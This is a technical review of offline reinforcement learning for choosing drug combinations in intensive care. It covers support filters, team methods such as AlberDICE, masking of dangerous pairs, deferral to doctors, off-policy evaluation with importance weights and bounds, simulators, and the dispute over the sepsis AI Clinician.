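A program can filter whole combinations and still use an additive value model, as Tang and colleagues did in their sepsis experiment. It can list the recorded combinations, remove those too rare among similar patients, and choose the one with the highest estimated value from the rest, without searching every possible combination. The ten-drug hospital's records contain only about 344 of the 1,024 possible combinations, and a database of 20,000 decisions can contain at most 20,000 different combinations, even for a hundred drugs.

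The filter can still fail because it relies on a model of what doctors do, and that model gives almost every combination some probability. If the model gives an unseen combination 0.3% and the most common one 27%, the ratio is 0.011, and a threshold of 0.3 blocks the unseen combination. With many drugs, the most common combination may have a probability of only 0.8%. An unseen combination at 0.3% then has a ratio of 0.375 and passes.

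### The same problem in teams of programs

This problem is common when training teams of cooperating programs, because each program usually acts on its own. *AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a two-player game. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 point if exactly one of them chooses 1. The data contain (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). In these data, choosing 1 looks better for each player, so methods that value the players' choices separately pick (1, 1), which is missing from the data and earns nothing. The two-drug example has the same structure, with 1 meaning that a drug is given.

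In a harsher version of the game, (1, 1) loses 2 points. A method based on separate values still chose that combination. Two other methods learned from whole combinations but then produced separate policies. Under these policies each player chose at random, and the average score was zero. AlberDICE found one of the two good combinations.

AlberDICE improves one member's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. It maximises

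expected reward − α · D_KL( p ‖ d )

where p is the distribution of states and combinations under the new policy, and d is their distribution in the data. The *KL divergence* D_KL is the average of log(p/d) under the new policy. If the policy sometimes chooses a combination with d = 0, the penalty is infinite. In the two-player game, once one player has settled on 1, the other can see that adding a second 1 would leave the data, and so chooses 0.

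The program trains an autoregressive model to estimate d. This model can represent a pattern such as "one or the other, but not both", but it may still give an unseen combination a small positive probability.

Matsunaga and colleagues prove that these alternating updates converge to a *Nash policy*, in which no member can increase the reward minus the penalty by changing only its own choices. The proof assumes that the program stores its policies in tables and solves each step exactly. A Nash policy need not be the best one, because changing one drug at a time may never find an improvement that requires stopping one drug and starting another in the same decision.

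A second test had two players crossing a narrow bridge from opposite sides. The data came entirely from perfect play, with player 1 crossing first in half of the recorded runs and player 2 in the other half. AlberDICE scored −1.27, close to the recorded average of −1.26. Imitating each player separately scored −2.21, although that varied a good deal between training runs. Separate imitation can therefore combine two good plans into a bad one, even when the data contain no mistakes.

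Matsunaga and colleagues also measured how often each method chose unfamiliar action combinations in the strategy game StarCraft. They trained a network to score how unfamiliar each combination was, then counted those that scored higher than 99.9% of the combinations in the data. ICQ builds the team's value from separate values for each member, and OMAR trains each member separately.

| Method | Map 1: unfamiliar combinations | Map 1: games won | Map 2: unfamiliar combinations | Map 2: games won |
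|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate imitation | 0.1% | 48% | 0.3% | 45% |
| ICQ | 54.7% | 12% | 26.2% | 31% |
| OMAR | 16.5% | 45% | 5.7% | 60% |
| AlberDICE | 4.8% | 67% | 1.6% | 63% |

AlberDICE chose far fewer unfamiliar combinations than ICQ or OMAR, although its lead over OMAR in games won on the second map is within the margin of error. Separate imitation chose the fewest but won fewer games than AlberDICE, so staying close to the data was not enough for good play. Separate imitation did much better in StarCraft than on the bridge, probably because the StarCraft data did not mix conflicting plans in the same way.

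### Changing one part of a recorded combination

Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, try to keep the training targets close to the data. Ordinary Q-learning replaces the whole recorded combination in the next state with the policy's choice. Their simplest method replaces only one sub-action:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, aᵢ from the policy, all other sub-actions from the record)

With ten drugs, one is replaced and the other nine stay as the doctors gave them. A fuller version, SPaCQL, averages targets with one, two, or more replacements. It weights each target in proportion to 1/u, where u is the disagreement among ten networks about the target's value. If the disagreement is 2 points for one replacement, 4 for two and 8 for three, the weights are 57%, 29% and 14%.

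The theory behind the method assumes that the members of the team chose independently when they produced the data. Jin and Montana then show that the shift away from the data grows in proportion to the number of members whose behaviour changes, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially. An extended theorem allows for coordinated behaviour by adding a term κ. The error in the policy's estimated value is at most

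ε₁ + ε₂ + 4γ / (1 − γ)² · [ Σ TV(πᵢ, μᵢ) + κ ]

TV(πᵢ, μᵢ) measures how much member i's new policy differs from its recorded behaviour, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. On the same scale, κ is the distance between the recorded combinations and what independent choices would have produced. For the patients who received either A or B, κ is 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the κ term alone adds 180 to the bound, although no value can exceed 10 because the theorem limits each reward to 1.

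A more basic difficulty is that ε₂, the largest error in the learned Q-function over all states and combinations, includes the error on combinations with no records. The theorem shows how changes in behaviour add up, but it doesn't bound extrapolation error.

Changing only one drug doesn't guarantee a supported combination either. If we take a patient who received A alone and change only the choice for B, we get A and B together, the missing pair. Jin and Montana acknowledge that the method may perform poorly when the recorded choices are tightly coordinated. The trained policy also makes all its choices at once, without a recorded combination to keep most of them fixed.

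Their results fit this account. SPaCQL had the highest average score in 10 of 16 tests, including all eight with random data or data from the early stages of training. It scored 94.3 in one of these eight, compared with 68 for the next best method. It never came first with expert data. Doctors choose treatments to go together, so hospital records probably resemble the expert data more closely.

### A recent test on sepsis records

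*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) modifies implicit Q-learning by adding a penalty based on the patient's state and the whole combination of actions together. For each recorded decision, the method finds the ten most similar decisions and calculates their average distance from it. The 30% of decisions with the smallest average distances get no penalty. For the rest, the method subtracts an amount from the reward that grows with the distance. It calculates all the penalties once, before training, so they add little computing time.

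Wanjari compared this method, called Geometric Pessimism, with ordinary implicit Q-learning on the 25 sepsis treatments in MIMIC-III:

| | Implicit Q-learning | With Geometric Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors, all decisions | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with doctors, end of stay | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Average difference from doctors' vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Average difference from doctors' fluid dose | 0.020 | 0.046 |
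| Estimated advantage over the doctors | −0.017 | +0.014 |

The results do not firmly support Wanjari's interpretation of the higher agreement at the end of the stay as a sign of safety, or of the positive advantage as active improvement. The final decisions include those for patients who died, and higher agreement could mean only that the policy chooses the most common treatment more often. The advantage comes from each method's own value estimates, and the study does not estimate survival. Geometric Pessimism also penalizes rare treatments, which doctors sometimes give, so part of its advantage may come from the penalty.

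The penalty also never applies to an unobserved combination, because the program calculates it only for decisions in the records. A proof in the paper covers unobserved combinations, but for a version that penalises them directly. The proof requires the penalty to be at least as steep as the sharpest change in true value between neighbouring combinations. If adding one drug to another can turn a value of 70 into 0, every combination one drug away from the records has to lose at least 70 points. A penalty large enough to guarantee safety would then rule out nearly every new combination.

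### Forbidding known dangers

If pharmacists know that two drugs are dangerous together, the designer can forbid the pair without a statistical test by setting its value to minus infinity, which is called *masking*. Masking can exclude dangerous combinations that a support filter would allow. For example, doctors prescribe opioids with benzodiazepines so often that the pair would pass almost any such filter.

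The mask must apply to the training target as well as the final choice. In the two-drug example, the additive model valued the pair at 80 and drug A alone at 70. If the program masks the pair only when it chooses a treatment, it gives A alone, but the value of the previous decision still includes 0.99 × 80 = 79.2 instead of 0.99 × 70 = 69.3. The policy would then favour treatments that lead to states where the forbidden pair has a high estimated value.

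An additive policy normally chooses each drug separately, so it can't directly apply a rule about a pair. If the only forbidden pair is A and B, the program can find the best combination without A and the best without B, and take the better of the two. A policy that chooses at random can draw again whenever it gets a forbidden combination. But in the example where patients received either A or B, redrawing raises the share of patients who get neither drug from 25% to 33%, and no patient in the records went without both.

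Rules can cover only known dangers, and they also have to account for drugs given in earlier decisions. A mask that checks only the current combination would not prevent the policy from giving a nitrate four hours after sildenafil. According to Landers and colleagues, SAINT's design allows masks, but these are for unavailable sub-actions, and they have not yet tested them systematically.

### Leaving the decision to a doctor

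When too few similar patients received a treatment, the system can leave the decision to the doctor instead of recommending it. This is safer than a fixed default. The AI Clinician's default, for example, was to give no treatment, which may be the worst choice for a patient in shock.

SPIBB, a method that Fujimoto and colleagues described but did not test, comes close to such a rule. It keeps the doctors' probability for every action with too few records and moves the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest value. Suppose doctors give neither drug 40% of the time, A alone 30%, B alone 29% and both 1%, and only the pair has too few records. If A alone has the highest value, the new policy gives A alone 99% of the time and both drugs 1%.

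A hospital could follow this rule without random draws by having the doctor choose a treatment first. If the records contain few examples of that choice, it stands. Otherwise, the system proposes the best of the treatments with enough records. The system also calculates its training targets from this mix of its own and the doctor's decisions, so its value estimates reflect the doctor's part in later treatment. SPIBB needs to count similar cases, which is difficult when patients have dozens of measurements. Fujimoto and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly for this reason.

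A strict minimum of 40 records would rule out the AI Clinician's recommended treatment in nearly all of the 100 states where Ji and colleagues found the fewest records of that treatment. The system would then have to suggest a more common treatment in those states or leave about a quarter of all decisions to the doctor.

The system should also check the patient's state. Kumar and colleagues note that a policy in use can encounter states that never appeared in its training. A filter on treatments would still leave some treatment to recommend for such a patient, so the system should hand the decision to a clinician when the nearest recorded patients are too different.

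### What caution costs

A filter that blocks every unsupported combination also blocks any that are good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the doctors never take the best action in some state, as in one setting of Tang and colleagues' simulator, batch-constrained Q-learning cannot discover that action, no matter how large the database is.

Pessimism has a similar drawback. Beeson and colleagues note that the penalty in conservative Q-learning amounts to imitating the recorded actions, good or bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random data grew. Part of that decline may be due to the smaller amount of expert data.

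In team tasks, *B3C* found that a method with a strong imitation penalty stayed close to the average quality of its data. Giving more weight to the estimated values sometimes helped, but often made them diverge. *B3C* therefore caps each target at the highest total reward in the dataset, which allowed a weaker imitation penalty. In a sepsis task that gives 100 points for survival, the cap would be 100, so it would not catch a harmful pair with an estimated value of 85.

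How cautious a policy should be depends on how bad the outcome could be. Suppose drug A alone has a value of 70, and the pair would have a value of 80 if the drugs don't interact. If an interaction would lower the pair's value to 60, giving both drugs has the higher expected value when the chance of that interaction is below 50%. If the interaction would be fatal, with a value of 0, the chance has to be below 12.5%. Records that include no patient on both drugs don't contain the information needed to estimate this chance.

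For treatments as consequential as those in intensive care, the policy should therefore, by default, choose only among whole combinations that enough similar patients received, follow the known rules about dangerous drugs, and otherwise leave the decision to the doctor. An untried combination that looks promising is a reason to consult pharmacologists and perhaps run a trial to gather the missing evidence under supervision.

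## Estimating how well the policy would do before it is used

A policy that chooses only well-recorded combinations can still be worse than the doctors, so its effect on patients has to be estimated before it is used. *Off-policy evaluation* does this with the records of patients whose treatment was chosen by doctors rather than the policy, and it is usually the only test available. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 45 relied on historical records alone, two used a simulated environment, and three tested their policies in people.

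### Reweighting the patients on record

The sepsis estimates described earlier came from a form of *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. For N patients, the estimated value of the policy is

V = (1/N) · Σ wₙ · Rₙ

where Rₙ is the total reward of patient n. The weight wₙ is a product with one factor for each decision in that patient's stay:

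wₙ = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / π_b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Suppose doctors give drug A to half of the patients in some state, and the new policy always gives it. Each patient who received A gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and so also represents a similar patient who did not. The other patients get a weight of zero.

If the policy makes one fixed choice in each state, a single disagreement during the stay reduces the patient's weight to zero. Suppose the doctors and the policy agree on 60% of decisions, independently at each step. After 10 decisions, they have agreed on every one for 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of patients. Out of 2,900 patients, that is about 17. After 13 decisions, it is about 4.

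Agreement between the policy and the doctors at one step is not really independent of agreement at the next, because a stable patient may receive the same common treatment throughout. The patients who keep a weight above zero are therefore unusual. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, only 25 of 3,855 test patients did, and their stays lasted 3.7 time windows on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a weight above zero, with an average stay of 6 windows.

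The weights can also become very large. If doctors had a 50% chance of making each of ten matching choices, the patient's weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Gottesman and colleagues found that the plain formula gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. The result is a weighted average of real outcomes, so it stays within the range, but it has some bias.

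### A combination that nobody received

Importance sampling requires the policy to stay within the support of the behaviour policy, but the formula still gives an answer when it does not. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients are in a state where the policy gives drug A alone. Doctors gave A alone to half of them, and that half had an average value of 70. The policy gives the other 100 patients both drugs, which nobody in their state received, so all 100 have a weight of zero.

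| Real value of giving both drugs | Real value of the policy | Plain estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (everyone survives) | 73 | 63 | 70 |
| 60 | 69 | 63 | 70 |
| 0 (everyone dies) | 63 | 63 | 70 |

The plain formula counts the missing outcomes as zero. If survival is scored as 100 and death as 0, this amounts to assuming that all 100 of these patients die. If death is scored as −100, it amounts to assuming that half of them survive, so the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The weighted formula leaves these patients out, which amounts to assuming that they would do as well as everyone else. The usual error bars don't account for the possibility that either assumption is wrong, because they reflect only the variation among patients whose outcomes are used.

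### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* expresses how many equally weighted patients would give an estimate of similar precision. A common formula is

ESS = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

This gives N if all N weights are equal and about 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. Gottesman and colleagues instead counted the patients with nonzero weights, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.

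Researchers have not agreed on a minimum effective sample size. Tang and colleagues required 200, about 7% of their validation patients, when they chose among sepsis policies, and the chosen policy fell slightly short of 200 in the final test. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) required 10% of the validation set. They studied a single treatment that doctors either give or withhold each day, and their final policy reached 3,168 out of 6,805 hospital stays.

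It is better to base the minimum effective sample size (ESS) on the difference the study needs to detect. If 90% of patients survive, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the standard error of the estimate is about 30/√ESS. An ESS of 25 gives an error of 6 points, 200 gives 2.1, and 900 gives 1. Showing that a policy raises survival by two points therefore requires about 900 effective patients, even if the doctors' own survival rate is known exactly.

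A large effective sample size does not prove that the data support the policy, because researchers often evaluate a softened version of it. The softened policy occasionally makes a different choice, so that fewer weights are zero. For example, *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) gives the policy's choice a probability of 99%, divides the other 1% equally among the other combinations, and caps the weights at 1,000.

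Suppose a policy gives every patient both drugs, while doctors gave a third of patients neither drug, a third only A, and a third only B. After softening, the policy has a 0.33% chance of making each of the doctors' three choices. If each patient has only one treatment decision, every patient gets the same weight, 0.0033/0.333 = 0.01. The weighted estimate therefore equals the average outcome under the doctors' care, and the effective sample size equals the whole database, even though no patient received the treatment the policy recommends.

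The average weight before normalisation would reveal the problem. Its expected value is the probability that the policy's choices remain within the support throughout the stay, so it should be close to 1. Here it is 0.01, and in the example with 1,000 patients it is 0.9. For long stays, this check is unreliable because a few very large weights can dominate the average.

The weights also depend on a model of what doctors do. If the model understates the probability of every recorded choice by 10%, the weight for a ten-decision record is 2.9 times its correct value. Normalising the weights cancels this error if it is the same for all patients, but not if it is larger for some kinds of patient than others.

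### Why other methods return a number anyway

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids weights by learning a Q-function for the policy under test. It repeatedly moves Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all combinations a′. The estimated value of the policy is its average value in the patients' first recorded states. Unlike Q-learning, this method does not look for the combination with the highest value. It uses whatever the policy would choose, but the policy may have chosen a combination precisely because its value was overestimated.

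In the earlier two-drug example, an additive model estimated the missing pair's value at 80, but its true value was 60. If the evaluator also uses an additive model, fitted Q-evaluation will again give about 80. This evaluation is circular because it relies on the same extrapolation that led the policy to recommend the pair. Testing on new patients does not help if none received both drugs. A flat model would probably give a different number, and a large gap between the two estimates would be a useful warning.

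*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* combines fitted Q-evaluation with a coverage score from a network trained to recognise recorded pairs of states and actions. From the saved versions of each policy, it keeps the 10% with the best coverage, then chooses the one with the highest estimated value. This should remove some of the worst extrapolation, but 10% of the versions always pass, even if none has adequate coverage.

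Another approach is to learn a model of how patients respond and run the policy on simulated patients. When Gottesman and colleagues did this, the policy's estimated value was about 70, compared with about 30 for the doctors, 21% of whose patients died. With their discount factor of 0.95 per window and an average stay of 13 windows, the value would be about 50 if nobody died. To reach 70, the policy would also have to shorten the average stay to about 7 windows.

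*Doubly robust* methods combine a learned value model with importance weights. They can reduce the variance, but they may also overestimate the policy's value if the model does. In the same study, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors under a weighted doubly robust estimate, but not under a weighted estimate that used no value model.

*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) estimates policy performance in four ways, using simulated patients, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust method. It warns that simulated results can be optimistic where data are sparse. Using several methods is sensible, but Zhao cautions that agreement between them is only a diagnostic, because they can share assumptions. Studies are also hard to compare. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of the field,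 describes evaluation as largely inconsistent and calls for a standard benchmark.

Some studies use a simpler check, plotting death rates against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. If deaths are lowest where the two match, the policy appears good. Gottesman and colleagues obtained the same U-shaped curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses, so confounding by indication can produce this pattern whatever the policy recommends.

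### Estimators made for combinations

If sub-actions act independently, an evaluator can weight the records separately for each one. Rebello, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Off-Policy Evaluation*, call this *decomposed importance sampling*. With D sub-actions, the estimate is

V = Σ over d of [ (1/N) · Σ wₙ,d · Rₙ,d ]

Here Rₙ,d is the part of patient n's reward that belongs to sub-action d, and wₙ,d is a product of probability ratios for that sub-action alone. The method needs the records to support only the individual sub-actions, so it can estimate the value of a combination that no patient received.

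It also uses more of the data. Suppose the 60% agreement in the earlier example came from two drugs, and the doctors agreed with the policy on each drug 77% of the time, independently of the other. The doctors' use of a given drug would then match the policy's at all ten decisions for about 225 of the 2,900 patients, compared with 17 for both drugs.

Rebello and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under the three conditions that make the additive Q-function exact, which concern transitions, rewards and policies. With further assumptions, including that the weights for different sub-actions are uncorrelated, its variance is no higher than that of ordinary importance sampling. The evaluator also has to know how to divide the state, the reward and both policies. Survival, for example, is a single outcome for the whole patient, and there is no obvious way to divide credit for it between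 the fluid and the vasopressor.

The tests used two small artificial problems. One was the single decision described earlier, in which the two sub-actions together are worth 2 + β. With 100,000 records, the decomposed estimates had almost no bias when β was zero, but the bias grew rapidly as the interaction β moved away from zero in either direction. When the conditions held, the decomposed estimates had lower variance than ordinary estimates at every sample size tested.

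The proof also requires doctors to choose each sub-action independently, given the state. If they sometimes give A and sometimes give B in the same state, they must therefore have some chance of giving both. This means the proof can cover a pair that is missing from the data by chance, but not one that doctors deliberately avoid.

Rebello and colleagues suggest treating sub-actions that interact as a single larger sub-action. Like a grouped value model, this can remove the bias but needs records of every combination within the group. Putting all the sub-actions into one group is equivalent to ordinary importance sampling.

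Tang and colleagues relate their additive model to an older linear method, published by Swaminathan and colleagues in 2017, for evaluating single decisions made of several parts, such as a list of recommended films. The method assumes that the reward for a list is the sum of contributions from each item in its position. Evaluators can then use records of other lists to estimate the value of a list that nobody saw. The assumption would fail if, for example, two nearly identical films each attracted viewers alone but together attracted few more than either did. Because the method evaluates single decisions, it also does not account for how one treatment affects later ones.

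### Reporting a range instead of a single number

An evaluator who does not want to assume independence can report the highest and lowest values consistent with the records. Rebello and colleagues cite a result by Sachdeva and colleagues (2020) that when the data do not cover some courses of action, the bias of ordinary importance sampling equals the reward missing from the estimate. If rewards have known limits, the evaluator can use them to bound the missing reward.

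Let u be the share of patients who would receive at least one unsupported combination under the policy, and let V_s be the average value for the others. If a patient's total reward must lie between R_min and R_max, the value of the policy lies between

(1 − u) · V_s + u · R_min and (1 − u) · V_s + u · R_max

In the example with 1,000 patients, u is 10% and V_s is 70, so the range is 63 to 73. The evaluator still has to add the sampling error in V_s and u, and confounding can make V_s wrong. But the range requires no assumption about how the two drugs act together.

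Over a long stay, the range can quickly become too wide to be useful. If unsupported recommendations are spread evenly over 13 decisions and survival is worth 100 points, the width of the range in points equals the percentage of patients affected:

| Share of decisions outside the support | Patients affected | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.3 points |
| 1% | 12% | 12 points |
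| 5% | 49% | 49 points |

If the same decisions are concentrated in a few patients, fewer stays are affected and the range is narrower.

Medical knowledge can also narrow the range. Suppose pharmacologists judge that the interaction between the two drugs lies between −20 and +5 points. The additive prediction for the pair was 80, so its value would lie between 60 and 85, and the value of the whole policy between 69 and 71.5. If the doctors' patients average 68, the policy now looks better, whereas under the wider range of 63 to 73 it could have been better or worse. The report should then say that the conclusion depends on the pharmacologists' judgement.

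### What simulators can add

An evaluator can carry out the policy's recommendations in a simulator and compare the results with the estimates. Frost and colleagues did this with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. US regulators accept the simulator they used as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. The only action was the insulin infusion rate. The researchers changed the simulator so that decisions came at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours, and used a partly trained program to generate 10 million steps of data.

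Three offline methods (imitation, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning) were each trained 50 times on the original data and 50 times on each of three versions rearranged into regular intervals of 10 minutes, 2 hours and 4 hours. Every policy trained on the 4-hour version did worse than the program that had produced the data, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data.

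Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect this failure. On data averaged over 2-hour or 4-hour windows, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline for policies that did no better than the baseline. On the original data, its predictions for the two Q-learning methods were fairly accurate. Fitted Q-evaluation can therefore work when the data are plentiful and represent the decisions accurately.

The time windows changed the apparent order of events. In real intensive care records, Frost and colleagues looked at cases where doctors adjusted insulin after an abnormal glucose reading. Even with 1-hour windows, the reading and the adjustment fell into the same window in more than 70% of cases, so the reading appeared to result from the adjustment it had prompted. The problem grew with wider windows, such as the 4-hour ones in the sepsis studies, which also hide the order in which a patient received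 two drugs.

The diabetes trial has only one action, so it contains no combinations of treatments and no interactions between them. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides a simulator with several treatments, which for sepsis are oxygen, vasopressor and intravenous fluid. It has 770 virtual patients, each with a separate model fitted to one real patient's record from MIMIC-III, and holds out 70 of them for testing. Each model combines simple equations for the body's processes with a neural network that corrects the equations' errors.

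Most of the experiments compare policies tailored to one patient, to a group of similar patients, or to the whole population. The measure is an organ failure score, where lower is better. For one method that learned by acting in the simulator at fixed intervals, the average scores after 96 hours were 5.63, 6.61 and 7.34 respectively. For offline learning, Wang and colleagues used 10 test patients:

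| Policy | Tailored to the patient | Tailored to the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Program that produced the data | 5.16 | – |
| Deep Q-learning | 7.81 | 9.34 |
| Conservative Q-learning with an added penalty for unfamiliar actions | 5.82 | 7.06 |

None of these offline policies improved on the program that produced their data. The extra caution helped, but the experiment did not test what happens when a harmful combination of actions is missing from the data.

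The sepsis equations would make such a test difficult because they contain no direct interaction between fluid and vasopressor. One equation raises lactate, a sign of poor circulation, in proportion to the vasopressor dose and lowers it in proportion to the fluid rate, with no term that depends on both. The neural networks could add an interaction, but each is trained on only one patient's data. The simulated effect of a combination that patient never received is therefore another extrapolation.

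MedGym also has a version for dangerously low blood pressure, which uses more detailed equations in which the vasopressor's effect levels off at high doses. Treatments may interact in this version, but the experiments do not examine harmful combinations. Wang and colleagues warn that matching the recorded course of an illness does not validate the simulator for every combination a policy might choose.

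A more direct test would be to build a simulator in which a combination of treatments has a harmful interaction of known size, remove that combination from the training data, and then train and evaluate the policy as usual. If a policy that gives the harmful combination still passes the evaluation, the hospital should not rely on the same procedure for real patients. Avoiding this error would be weaker evidence that the procedure is reliable, because real interactions may differ from the simulated one.

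### The report to ask for

Zhao proposes an "evidence card" for healthcare studies. It includes estimates from at least two families of methods, their confidence intervals, the effective sample size, the policy's distance from the doctors' behaviour, and the share of decisions outside reliable support. An evaluator should ask for three further details if the policy chooses combinations.

The report should give the share of decisions in which the policy leaves the support of the data and the share of patients affected, both overall and for each important type of patient. A policy that is outside the support for 1% of decisions overall might be outside it for most decisions about patients in severe shock. The designer should fix the rule for what counts as supported, such as a minimum of 40 similar patients, before seeing any estimated values.

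**The value with usual care in place of unsupported recommendations.** Here the doctors decide whenever the policy would choose an unsupported combination. The two probabilities in the importance weight are then equal, so that decision multiplies the weight by 1 and excludes no patients. If doctors made five of the ten decisions in the earlier example, about 225 of the 2,900 patients would still count. That is as many as with the decomposed estimator, but without assuming that the drugs act independently.

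Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy handed decisions back to doctors in 36 of 60 patient states. They chose states where the treatment seemed to make little difference to the outcome, rather than states with poor support. No policy reached their minimum effective sample size without this step. With it, the estimated death rate fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points.

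An estimate of this kind applies only if the system really does leave those decisions to the doctors. If it will still display the unsupported recommendations, the report also needs the range of possible values. The figures below are invented:

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions outside the support | 1% |
| Patients with at least one such decision | 12% |
| Survival under the doctors | 90% |
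| Estimated survival with usual care in place of those decisions | 91% (95% interval 89–93%) |
| Effective sample size of that estimate | 600 |
| Possible survival if doctors follow every recommendation | 80–92%, before sampling error |

The range in the last row assumes that 91% of the other patients survive. This policy might be slightly better than the doctors when it leaves unsupported decisions to them, but the estimate is too uncertain to show it. If doctors followed every recommendation, survival could be up to 10 percentage points lower than it is now.

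Pharmacists and doctors should review a list of the new combinations. The coverage audit already shows how often the policy would recommend each one, but reviewers also need to know which patients would receive it, at what doses, and what else those patients would have received in the preceding hours. The list should include combinations that the policy rarely chooses, because a rare combination can be fatal and still hardly change the average. Reviewers should judge each combination before they see its estimated value, which is only the model's extrapolation.

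## What learned policies have recommended in intensive care and other risky settings

When researchers have gone through the recommendations of intensive care policies, most of the questionable advice they found involved treatments that doctors gave rarely, or even quite often, rather than combinations that nobody had tried. Some of it had little to do with gaps in the data. The main cases are:

| Policy | Questionable advice | In the records for similar patients? | Likely cause |
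|---|---|---|---|
| Early sepsis policy | Minimal treatment for severe organ failure | Rarely or never | Extrapolation |
| AI Clinician | High vasopressor doses where doctors usually gave none | Rarely | Averages based on a handful of patients |
| Hourly version of the AI Clinician | No treatment during hours of low blood pressure | Unclear | Disputed: reward, time windows or an unusual patient |
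| Policy for ventilation only | Too many patients on ventilators | Yes | No other treatment to choose from |
| Low blood pressure policy | No treatment for the most severe cases | Yes | Patients who did badly whatever the treatment |

### What the AI Clinician recommended

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it with 17,083 intensive care admissions from Boston and tested it on 79,073 from other American hospitals. They counted how often each treatment led from one of 750 patient states to another, then calculated the best policy for the resulting model rather than using Q-learning. On a scale from −100 (everyone dies) to +100 (everyone survives), the median estimate in the test hospitals was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors.

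*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reports that a learned policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. The policy would have given the higher doses to patients who also received more fluid, so it differed from the doctors in both how much vasopressor it used and how it combined the two treatments.

The filter described earlier removed any treatment with fewer than five records in a state, so every recommended treatment appeared in the data, but many were rare. Ji and colleagues identified the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest. In 99 of them, the doctors' most common treatment included no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100, and in 49 of those the dose was in the upper half of all nonzero doses.

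One patient affected was the woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. About 20 hours into her stay, her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both fluid and vasopressor, and they later gave her drugs to remove excess fluid. The policy recommended restarting both treatments at higher doses. Ji and colleagues think this would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs.

They also found a fault caused by how the AI Clinician's developers had prepared the data. The records covered at most 20 time windows per patient. If a patient stayed in intensive care longer, the program treated the stay as finished and added the patient's 90-day outcome. The model therefore learned that a stay could end at almost any moment, even for someone in critical condition. Doctors normally take patients off vasopressors and watch them for a while before discharge, but in simulated stays that ended in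 discharge and survival, 52.8% of patients were still on a vasopressor in the last window. In the real records, the figure was 4.9% for patients who were actually discharged and 10.3% for survivors whose records had been cut short.

The four-hour windows may have added to the problem because the AI Clinician recorded the highest vasopressor dose in each one. A patient who needed the drug only briefly at the start of the last window would appear in the data to have left while still on it.

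Another patient had advanced lung cancer, and the model seems to have had too little information about it. He survived in all five simulated stays, but in reality he died soon after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. Fluids and vasopressors would not have treated the tumour, and more records of rare treatment combinations would not have corrected the prediction.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

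A policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 models the developers built. In response, Jeter, Josef and colleagues built their own version of the system in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They used data from 5,366 patients in the Boston database, all of whom had received both treatments, and divided each stay into hours. About 40% of these patients died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a death rate of about 30%.

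Despite this good estimate, the policy recommended no treatment for one patient during much of a 15-hour period in which the patient's blood pressure was often below the recommended 65 mmHg.

Jeter and colleagues criticise the original design for basing its reward only on survival, so that nothing directly taught the program to correct low blood pressure. They add that four-hour windows can hide the fall in blood pressure that led a doctor to give a vasopressor. They also blame the evaluation, which gives little weight to patients whose doctors acted differently from the policy.

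Komorowski and colleagues replied that an example of one patient, from a different model trained on different data, shows nothing about the AI Clinician. They also found the example odd, because the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose. If the records contain many such decisions, the policy may have learned from doctors not to raise the dose when blood pressure is low.

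They defended rewarding only survival on medical grounds. Trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets in sepsis, and treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes made long-term survival worse. This is a good reason not to reward blood pressure for its own sake, but a reward based only on survival gives the program a single outcome from which to learn the effects of a dozen or more decisions. They also accepted that four-hour windows are "quite coarse" and described them as an initial compromise.

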